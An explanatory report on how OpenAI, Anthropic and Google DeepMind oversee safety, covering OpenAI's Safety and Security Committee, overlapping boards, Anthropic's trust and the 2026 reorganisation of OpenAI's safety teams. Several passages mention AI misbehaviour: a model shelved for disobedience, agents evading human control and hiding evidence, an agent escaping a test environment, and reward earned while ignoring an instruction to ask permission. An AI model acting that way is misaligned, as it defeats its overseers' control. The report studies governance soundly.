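OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee of independent directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat through the 2023 crisis, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

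The 2025 terms let the committee require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is below every risk threshold in OpenAI's framework. The thresholds don't cover some faults, such as the disobedience that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee could have halted that release for disobedience alone.

The other power is an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. With a right of approval, the company must ask the committee before a launch and cannot go ahead without an answer, so the committee doesn't have to find out about the launch in time to halt it. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on one by TechCrunch, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still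 gives the final decision to the chief executive or his designee. Both descriptions can be right if management decides to launch and the committee must then agree.

The contract between the foundation and the company would settle this. OpenAI must give it to California's attorney general but has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the restructuring by lawyers at two advocacy groups, points out that the public does not know what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" action. A product launch probably qualifies. The lawyers also want to know whether the committee had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be classified as an ordinary sale. It is also unclear whether the committee can halt training. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the public terms mention halting only releases.

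The SSC's members also need to know what is going on inside the company. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety. This is an improvement on 2023, but if managers don't tell the directors about a problem, Kolter won't learn of it from the directors' papers. The committee's members work on it part-time, and they would need staff of their own to read incident reports and question engineers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff to oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money.

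The company must supply the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. So the foundation appears to have the authority to staff the committee properly, and a failure to do so would be at least partly its own choice. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the foundation has no duty to carry out itself. But he did not mention the foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety work.

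### One group of directors, two boards

OpenAI's foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but in June 2026 seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". Two separate boards might give the chief executive conflicting instructions, and directors who see the company's business plans are better placed to judge what its managers tell them. But a director who approves a launch as a member of the company's board may then have to review it as a member of the foundation's.

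Kolter was the only director who sat on the foundation's board alone. The agreements with the attorneys general required the foundation to have a second such director within a year. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, but to both boards. Not For Private Gain also noted that both men ran companies that were large enough customers of OpenAI to be profiled on its website. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board alone. By then nine of its eleven directors sat on both boards, so the overlap had fallen only from 88 per cent to 82.

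*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. California's memorandum required a "current" director of the foundation to serve only there, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that position. This wording could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a seat at the company. Christiano clearly satisfies the Delaware condition, which asks only for two directors who are not on the company's board.

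The overlap matters less on the SSC, where Christiano's arrival made a larger difference. If the members OpenAI named in 2024 are all still there, two of the committee's five members now have no vote on the company's board. The other three sit on both boards and could outvote them. All five must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. But the three with two seats spend the rest of the month discussing revenue, competitors and a possible stock-market listing. The agreement requires annual training on their duties, but this seems unlikely to make them put those concerns out of mind.

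### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's centre for testing AI. He was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust and served until he joined the government in 2024.

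In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September 2026, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years. He gave these figures to convey his subjective beliefs, not as the output of a model. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

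The first part of the argument is about speed. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and Christiano thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once research was automated, AI systems would build better AI systems, which would do still more research. He thought this loop might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the whole field had made in nearly a decade. The second part is about agents' motives. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent might learn to get it by evading human control and hiding the evidence. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this was no longer only theoretical.

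Christiano joined because he believed that OpenAI "could significantly reduce risk" if it rose to the occasion. A developer can slow its work, publish evidence about its safeguards and help write common standards without waiting for a law. But he did not claim that one committee could solve the problem, because he thought that reaching an acceptable level of risk would also take coordination within and between countries. He said his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the public to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

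That last request is a good test of his own appointment. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. *OpenAI Report Card* said the timing looked like public relations, since the appointment came during an uproar over safety and about six weeks before the deadline. Both could be true, because a company may appoint a critic to look serious and still give him a vote. He votes on the SSC and the foundation's board but only observes on the company's board. He also kept his post as a government adviser, where he must recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

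### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but no nonprofit owns or controls it. It announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic picked the first group. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose main purpose is to elect and remove directors.

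The trust was designed to elect more directors in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, starting with one of five and reaching a majority of the board within four years. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Neither man had made his career in AI safety, so the trust seems to have been looking for experience of running large companies at least as much as for technical knowledge of the risks.

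To stop a launch, the trustees would have to find out about the problem and persuade the directors they had elected, who would then have to win a board vote. The board could then instruct the chief executive or replace him. If the directors disagreed with the trustees, the trustees could elect others, but that would take even longer. The trust can change what kind of people run Anthropic over several years, but decisions about a model due out within days belong to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board.

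Anthropic argues that the trust is needed because the law allows a public benefit corporation's directors to put the public first, but stockholders still elect them and can replace them for doing so. A director whom the trust elects can vote to delay a profitable model without fearing that investors will remove them. The trust also divides power in a way that OpenAI's overlapping boards do not, because trustees neither work at the company nor sit on its board.

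Critics of Anthropic's trust focus on who can change its rules. Most amendments need the agreement of the trustees together with the directors or the stockholders. But under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic defended the provisions by saying that the trust was an experiment and might turn out to have serious faults.

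In a 2024 essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the AI-safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the majorities investors would need to override the trustees. If they needed 95 per cent of the votes, overriding the trustees would be hard. If they needed much less, a few large investors might be able to do it as soon as the trust became inconvenient. Outsiders were being asked to rely on the trust without the figures they needed to judge its strength, though this doesn't show that the trust is weak. Anthropic gave the right to sue trustees who neglect their task to the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders, but not to the public the trust is supposed to benefit.

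The clearest known test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change. If they objected, they did not stop it, because the policy then in force gave them only a right to be consulted.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a promise of an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never disclosed who sat on it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders then spent several years negotiating for more autonomy from Google. One idea was to adopt the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use. The founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

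Google ended the talks with DeepMind in 2021 without giving it a new legal structure. DeepMind had little leverage because it relied on Google for money and computing power. It had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company had waived a debt of £1.1 billion. A founder could have resigned in protest, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do two years later, but Google would have kept the models, the data and the name. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

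Google DeepMind's safety councils are committees of managers, with no independent body to back them. Above them is the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of shareholder votes through special shares. They could insist on safety over profit, and other shareholders could not easily stop them, but no trust or foundation has the job of making them do so.

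The comparison also shows why timing matters. Anthropic made its trust part of its corporate structure while it was young and investors were eager to get in. OpenAI's nonprofit was in place before the company had investors. DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold the company, when they no longer had the control to insist on it.

### What the record supports

The case for these bodies is that someone must be able to refuse a profitable launch without losing their position. In an ordinary company, investors can replace directors who refuse too often. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust remove that threat for some or all of the directors, and OpenAI's rule about the mission sets how its directors should decide. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) gives OpenAI's position that the nonprofit remains in control of the business. A veto can also affect managers'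 decisions without being used. Managers who expect OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to ask for a particular test will run it beforehand, and there will be no record of the committee's effect.

Critics reply that investors were never the only source of pressure. OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023, and that made no difference. The company still needed capital, computers and its staff, who wanted it to succeed under the leader they trusted. The 2025 terms don't change this, and the foundation now has a financial interest of its own. It owned 26 per cent of the company at the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, and by September 2026 the stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If the foundation halts an important model, it may reduce the money it has for grants.

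The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen as saying that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too sweeping, since the board had tried once, two years earlier, by dismissing the chief executive, although the attempt failed.

There is now some evidence that the SSC has delayed releases. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain also quotes him as saying that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and reports that he said nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press release, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models he meant,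 how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

The lack of resistance from OpenAI's managers could mean that they accept the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or that the SSC asked only for delays of a few days that nobody minded. The SSC is not known to have refused a release that management was determined to make. OpenAI's public explanations for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra don't attribute the decision to the SSC. There is no public example of Anthropic's trust blocking a decision, and DeepMind never obtained a body that could have blocked one.

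Still, the two delays suggest that a modest power may be more useful than a drastic one. When the 2023 board dismissed Altman, every employee had to take sides, and the company's future was in doubt. A committee that holds back one model for three weeks threatens no one's job and gives investors little reason to organise. It can also justify the delay by pointing to a missing test. If the SSC delayed a model for a year, or refused to release one on which the company's next round of funding depended, it would face much the same opposition as the old board. Most of its members also sit on the company's board, so they would have to oppose their colleagues there.

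Toner has reached a similar conclusion about the limits of relying on individuals. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports a November 2026 interview in which she said she would "of course" vote to remove Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that include more people and more points of view. In 2024 she and McCauley had gone further, arguing in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

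Her own part in the story may colour her view, but the facts of 2023 support it quite well. A board can resist management only if it has information, its own staff and some outside backing. The attorneys general now provide part of that backing at OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of the lawyers behind the 2026 review, told Fortune (2025) that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could remain words on paper. Kolter's testimony is a reason to think they are more than that. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by publishing the dates of the two delays, the models involved and the committee's reasons.

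## What powers do safety leaders have, and should their teams be separate?

Most safety leaders at AI companies cannot block a launch alone, and they depend on other executives for staff and computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president who is also responsible for research. The change revived an old disagreement about whether the people who check a model should work for the people who build it.

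### Three jobs

OpenAI's head of safety systems, whom the company also calls its head of safety, manages teams that test its models and train them to behave safely. Johannes Heidecke held the post from 2024 until July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that his work covered alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards. With rule-based rewards, staff write rules for good answers, for instance that a refusal should be brief and not lecture the user, and a model scores answers against those rules during training. Other staff work on safety after release. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and act against those who break the rules.

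The head of preparedness has the narrower job of working out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus shares, seeking someone to run the capability tests, threat models and work on protections as one process. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Sam Altman as calling him "by far the best candidate" and reports that the two planned to make changes across the company. The job gives its holder a lot of influence over what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive know about a model.

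Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than either. Besides sharing the final decision with the chief executive, the officer had several duties under version 2.2 of the policy. These were to make sure the policy had enough resources, decide how to interpret it in unclear cases, and promptly tell the board about any breach that posed a material risk. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

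### What their influence depends on

Two people with the same title can have very different amounts of power, depending on five things:

- Reporting line: the manager who sets a safety leader's pay, and can replace them, has some influence over how hard they will argue.
- Budget: a leader who can't hire has to choose which risks to leave untested.
- Computing power: safety tests and alignment research run on the same scarce chips as training and products, so someone has to decide who goes first.
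- Sign-off: if a launch needs the safety leader's signature, the product team has to satisfy them. If it needs only their advice, the product team can try to persuade the chief executive instead.
- Access to the board: a safety leader who can reach the directors only through the chief executive can't easily complain to them about the chief executive.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles in 2015 under which a bank's chief risk officer should have direct access to the board. A bank should get the board's approval before removing its risk officer and should generally announce the removal publicly. It should also discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The published terms of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general contain no similar provisions for its head of safety. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask managers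 for information, but that doesn't stop those managers from replacing the person who compiles it.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind, were to lead it. They had four years to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

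Many people understood OpenAI's promise to mean a fifth of the company's computing power, but the wording allows a much smaller share, which could shrink as the company secured more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. A fifth of that, spread evenly over four years, is five units a year. If the company then secured 300 units in one year and 900 in the next, the team would get less than 2 per cent of the first year's total and about half of 1 per cent of the second's.

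By several accounts, OpenAI did not keep even the narrow version of its promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it never came close to receiving 20 per cent. Leike, who had resigned a few days earlier, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune's sources were unnamed and Leike had just left after a dispute, so they may not have given OpenAI's side fairly. But Leike co-led the team and knew which requests had failed.

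The announcement set no yearly amount and named nobody who could check the allocation or make managers hand over computing power they wanted to use elsewhere. In Bovens's terms, the company was an actor with no forum to answer to. When the promise failed, Leike could argue with his managers or resign.

A fixed percentage of computing power isn't necessarily the right way to support safety research, because some promising ideas need very little and a team that has to use up a quota may waste it. A better promise might guarantee a minimum each quarter, let the head of safety decide how to use it, and require a report to the SSC whenever managers take some of it back. OpenAI made a new promise in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was increasing the computing power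 devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act. The article gives no figure for the increase, so the promise is even harder to check than the one from 2023.

### Five teams and their leaders

OpenAI at first divided its safety work largely by how far off the danger was. In December 2023, according to Сизов, Safety Systems worked to prevent misuse of existing models and products, Preparedness dealt with dangerous capabilities in the newest models, and Superalignment worked on the safety of future superintelligent ones. OpenAI later added two smaller groups. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission among staff and the public.

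| Team | Period | Leaders | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Both left. OpenAI moved the work into other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI dissolved it when Brundage left |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it and made Achiam chief futurist. He left later in 2026 |
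| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Aleksander Madry, until July 2024; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, until spring 2025; Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI denies this |
| Safety Systems | From 2023 | Lilian Weng, until 2024; Johannes Heidecke, until July 2026; Saachi Jain, since then | OpenAI put it under the vice-president of research and safety in July 2026 |

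The table omits David Robinson, who resigned in October 2026, although some reports describe him as the head of OpenAI's safety department. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team from 2024, which can't be right if Heidecke ran it in those years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. That fits his work, which included helping to write system cards.

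### The merger with research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader and that Heidecke was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke as interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. By mid-August the company was calling her "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

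Stan notes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. It was not a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July. Heidecke left as his post was losing some of its independence, but the timing doesn't show whether he objected to the change, lost out in it or had already decided to go.

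Chen defended the merger by arguing that safety staff who work closely with researchers find problems earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). His critics could accept that and still object to the new reporting line, because researchers and safety staff can attend the same meetings and share code without having the same manager.

### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

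Three weeks later, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team and gave senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risk, according to an August report in the Financial Times. OpenAI described this as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeats the account but relies on the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

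OpenAI's spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. Constantin admits not asking OpenAI for comment before publishing the first version of the article. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two sides agree on most of the facts: separate leaders are responsible for separate dangers, those leaders report to the head of safety, and the work continues. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team, which matters mainly because of what the word implies about coordination. Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July. The August statement names Jain but not Scandinaro.

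Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. This could be a serious weakness, because some dangers span more than one subject. For example, an agent might be fairly good at both hacking and running experiments without supervision. The cyber and self-improvement leaders could each find it below their own limit, even if the two skills together let it escape a test environment and keep working. One group that studied both would be more likely to notice. On the other hand, all the subject leaders report to Jain, and the SAG reviews the results across all categories. OpenAI could answer the criticism by saying who is responsible for combining the evidence, and whether that is still a head of preparedness.

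### Why put safety staff inside research?

Some faults are much easier to fix during training than after it. For example, an agent might earn a reward for finishing a task even when it has ignored an instruction to ask permission. A safety researcher who reads the training records every day might notice this in the first week and change the reward. A separate team that received the finished model two months later would have to ask the company to repeat part of the training when product managers had already announced a release date.

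Embedded staff also know more. They can see failed experiments, read the code and ask the person at the next desk why a test score changed. A separate reviewer sees what the builders choose to write down and may not know what else to ask for.

The incidents of 2026 lend some support to this view. In September an OpenAI representative blamed them partly on a lack of measures for spotting misaligned behaviour and partly on models advancing faster than expected, according to Сизов. If that explanation is right, safety staff needed to be closer to training. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had already begun building alignment and security safeguards into earlier stages of development. But the explanation comes from the company, which has an obvious reason to blame missing tools rather than its managers' priorities.

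Embedding a safety team in research doesn't guarantee it resources either. Superalignment was a research team co-led by the chief scientist, yet it reportedly couldn't get the computing power it had been promised.

### Why keep some of them outside?

The case for separation is that someone must be able to object to a launch without reporting to a person who wants it. Jain now reports to a vice-president with duties in both research and safety. If she thinks a model needs another month of testing, she may have to delay a project her manager is responsible for. The guidelines OpenAI proposed in September would let the head of safety veto a training run. To use that veto, Jain might have to overrule plans her manager had approved, and then discuss her performance with the same manager.

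Putting one manager in charge of both research and safety can reduce the number of recorded objections even when there are just as many reasons to object. This can happen even if the manager is careful and honest. They will settle many conflicts on their own or in a short conversation with two subordinates, and the chief executive then hears that the teams agree. If safety and research had separate managers who disagreed, one of them would have to take the matter higher, and the people above them would at least learn of the disagreement.

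California makes a broader accusation in its lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is one party's allegation, and it concerns the whole company rather than one reporting line. If it is true, the arguments for separation become stronger, because an embedded safety researcher would work inside that culture every day.

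A separate safety team is easy to ignore if it has nothing to approve. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, which were both separate from the teams building models. Other managers did not need approval from either team, so closing them did not delay any launches.

### Three lines inside an AI company

Jonas Schuett's version of the three lines model suggests that much of this argument treats different jobs as one. Researchers who train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests belong in the first line, embedded with the people who build it, because they are making the product safer. The people who decide whether the tests were good enough belong in the second line and should have a different manager.

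OpenAI's Safety Systems department mixes the first two lines, because it both trains models to behave well and supplies evidence about whether they do. The SAG is closer to a second line, since it sets limits and questions the evidence, but the chief executive or his designee appoints its members. Schuett thinks the three lines model could help a company find risks that nobody is covering and give its directors a better view of what managers are doing. Applying it to OpenAI's arrangements would mean leaving most safety researchers where they are and moving a small number of evaluators out of the research organisation.

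Schuett developed the case for the third line in a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors check whether the system of safety tests works, but do not normally repeat the tests themselves. For example, they might check whether the version each team tested in the last five launches was the version the company released. That would have caught the mistake in the imaginary launch of ten teams, where the biology team tested a model that other staff then changed. Auditors could also give worried employees someone to speak to outside their chain of managers. Schuett also lists limitations: audits slow people down, senior managers can win the auditors over, and an auditor who doesn't understand frontier models will miss important problems.

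Critics of the three lines model have better evidence than its supporters, because banks used it before the financial crisis. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. In a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto also found that the first line had incentives to take risks, and that the second was often neither independent nor expert enough to stop it. They proposed treating outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

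Expertise is an even bigger problem for AI companies than for banks. Few people understand how the newest models behave, and most of them work on building such models, which makes the conflict Thompson described between independence and inside knowledge worse. But the critics' findings don't support putting everybody under the research department. The commission complained that the banks' checkers had too little standing, and a merged reporting line would not give them more.

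In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its work from inside. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. These assessors resemble the fourth line that Arndorfer and Minto proposed. They are freer than Jain because they don't work for Glaese or Chen, but they can't order anyone to stop.

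### What experts thought in 2023

The idea of risk officers and auditors for AI companies had wide support before most of these events. In spring 2023, Schuett and his colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. The survey measured how far they agreed with 50 statements about what laboratories working towards very general AI should do.

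One of the survey's 50 statements was that laboratories should have a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for managing risk. Another was that they should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. On average, respondents agreed with both, as they did with all the other statements. Some other practices had nearly unanimous support, with 98 per cent agreeing that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities and assess risks before deployment.

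The survey recorded opinions at the time, so it can't show that either post makes a company safer. More than two fifths of those invited did not reply, and the organisers chose whom to ask. People may also agree more readily with sensible-sounding practices when they don't have to weigh the drawbacks. Respondents who supported internal audit, for example, did not have to say whether it was worth delaying a launch by a month. They also replied before OpenAI's Preparedness team and the first frontier safety frameworks existed, so they could not judge how such arrangements have worked.

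### NASA after Columbia

Robinson criticizes OpenAI's safety work for lacking redundancy, the extra checks that keep one failure from becoming a disaster. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an interview from NPR, he compares AI development with aviation, where other safeguards should stop an aircraft from crashing if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box. Tom's Hardware reports that he wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in aviation and nuclear engineering. A second check adds little protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. For example, two reviewers who share a manager and a deadline may both give in to the same pressure.

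NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a good test of this argument. A piece of foam hit the left wing during the launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The investigation board found that the shuttle programme's managers controlled too much. They were responsible for the schedule and budget, and they could also waive technical requirements. The programme also funded the safety staff. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide all waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. NASA created one and later reorganised it, giving engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate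 from that of each programme's managers.

The arrangement faced a public test before Discovery's flight in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching, because foam might again break off and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. The two officials accepted that this plan protected the astronauts, and the flight succeeded.

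Because NASA's safety officials were independent, Griffin had to hear their objection, answer it and take responsibility for launching anyway. They did not have the final decision, and their independence doesn't prove that they were right. At an AI company, similarly independent officials might be in charge of the required safety tests. If a team wanted to launch before testing the final version, it would need a waiver from someone whose budget and pay did not depend on the launch. The chief executive could overrule a refusal, but only in their own name and with the objection on record.

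The comparison has limits. NASA launched a shuttle a few times a year and had detailed engineering requirements, while AI researchers constantly produce new versions of a model and still disagree about which tests matter. An authority can't properly decide whether to waive a requirement that nobody has written, and OpenAI's 2025 framework did not describe the safeguards for a Critical model. Independence is also hard to keep. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the Columbia investigators still found it too dependent on the programme it was supposed to check.

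### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is not a clear example of separation. Kaplan understood the models as well as anyone and was senior enough to contradict other executives. But he also helped lead the company's research, so he had to judge work in which he had a large stake.

Anthropic's policy addressed one version of this conflict by letting staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously and requiring that reports about the officer's own conduct go to the board. These measures protect against an officer who breaks the rules, but they do less about an honest officer who has spent months on a model and would like to believe it is safe.

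Google DeepMind has put much of its technical safety research inside the laboratory. Anca Dragan leads its AI safety and alignment work, and the company's safety councils review the results. This combination of embedded researchers and partly separate reviewers is close to what the three lines model recommends. Lila Ibrahim, who has co-chaired one of the councils, mainly runs the company's operations, which gives her some distance from any one research project. But the same chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is responsible for both research and review.

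In all three companies, the person with the most formal responsibility for safety either helps to lead research or works under someone who does. Anthropic offsets this with a stronger right of approval, and Google DeepMind with its councils. OpenAI relies mainly on the SSC, which is outside management. The committee's access to Jain is therefore especially important, because she may know about an objection that no longer appears in the papers when the directors receive them.

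### What departures can prove

At least six of the ten people who led the five OpenAI teams in the table have left the company. Their departures could mean that OpenAI does not take safety seriously, as critics often conclude from numbers like this, but they don't prove it. Other AI companies compete fiercely for the same people, and OpenAI has been losing senior staff in other roles too. Mint lists ten prominent departures in 2026 besides Robinson's, including Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, but also the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers.

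Showing that safety staff leave unusually fast requires knowing how many people work in each department and how many leave each year. Even if the rate is high, people might be leaving because managers ignore them, because the work is exhausting, or because a competitor offers more money and computing power. Dismissals should be considered separately from resignations. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called a breach of trust. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports that the company denied punishing them for raising concerns.

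Stated reasons are better evidence than numbers. Leike named a resource that his team had lacked, a claim that others could confirm or deny. Robinson's explanation is broader. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that OpenAI fixed safety problems only after they appeared, and that the fast pace made this next to impossible to change from inside. He saw the work first-hand for more than three years, but someone who leaves in frustration may remember refused requests better than successful ones, and colleagues who stayed may have seen improvements that he did not.

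High turnover makes past decisions harder to investigate, whatever anyone's motives. A committee that wants to know why OpenAI accepted a particular test in 2024 may have to ask someone who no longer works there and has no obligation to explain. The new leader can truthfully say that the decision was made before they arrived. Detailed records help, but they rarely include doubts that people raised and then dropped.

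A long vacancy is more revealing than a resignation, because the company largely controls how long it lasts. OpenAI had no permanent head of preparedness from spring 2025 until February 2026, and in that time it launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High for biological risk. Heidecke's department was responsible for preparedness tests, so testing could continue. But OpenAI had no executive whose whole job was to assess catastrophic risk while its products were reaching the risk thresholds that person was supposed to monitor.

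## Why is ethics work called invisible or powerless?

People who work on ethics in technology companies usually have even less formal authority than safety leaders. A frontier safety framework at least gives a safety team thresholds to test against and a place in the launch decision. Most ethics staff have to persuade product teams to make changes that the teams are free to refuse. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from interviews with the people who do it.

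### Interviews from 2019 to 2023

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All the companies had more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed mainly because of outside pressure, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. They struggled to say what their companies meant by ethics or which department it belonged to. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

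That remark helps explain how much influence such staff have. If executives value ethics as insurance against scandal, they will listen to ethics staff most closely just after a scandal. Metcalf and colleagues also worried that companies would accept only ethics that suited their existing beliefs, such as that technology can solve most problems and that the market should decide what gets built. An employee who suggests a better filter would then fit in more easily than one who suggests not building the product.

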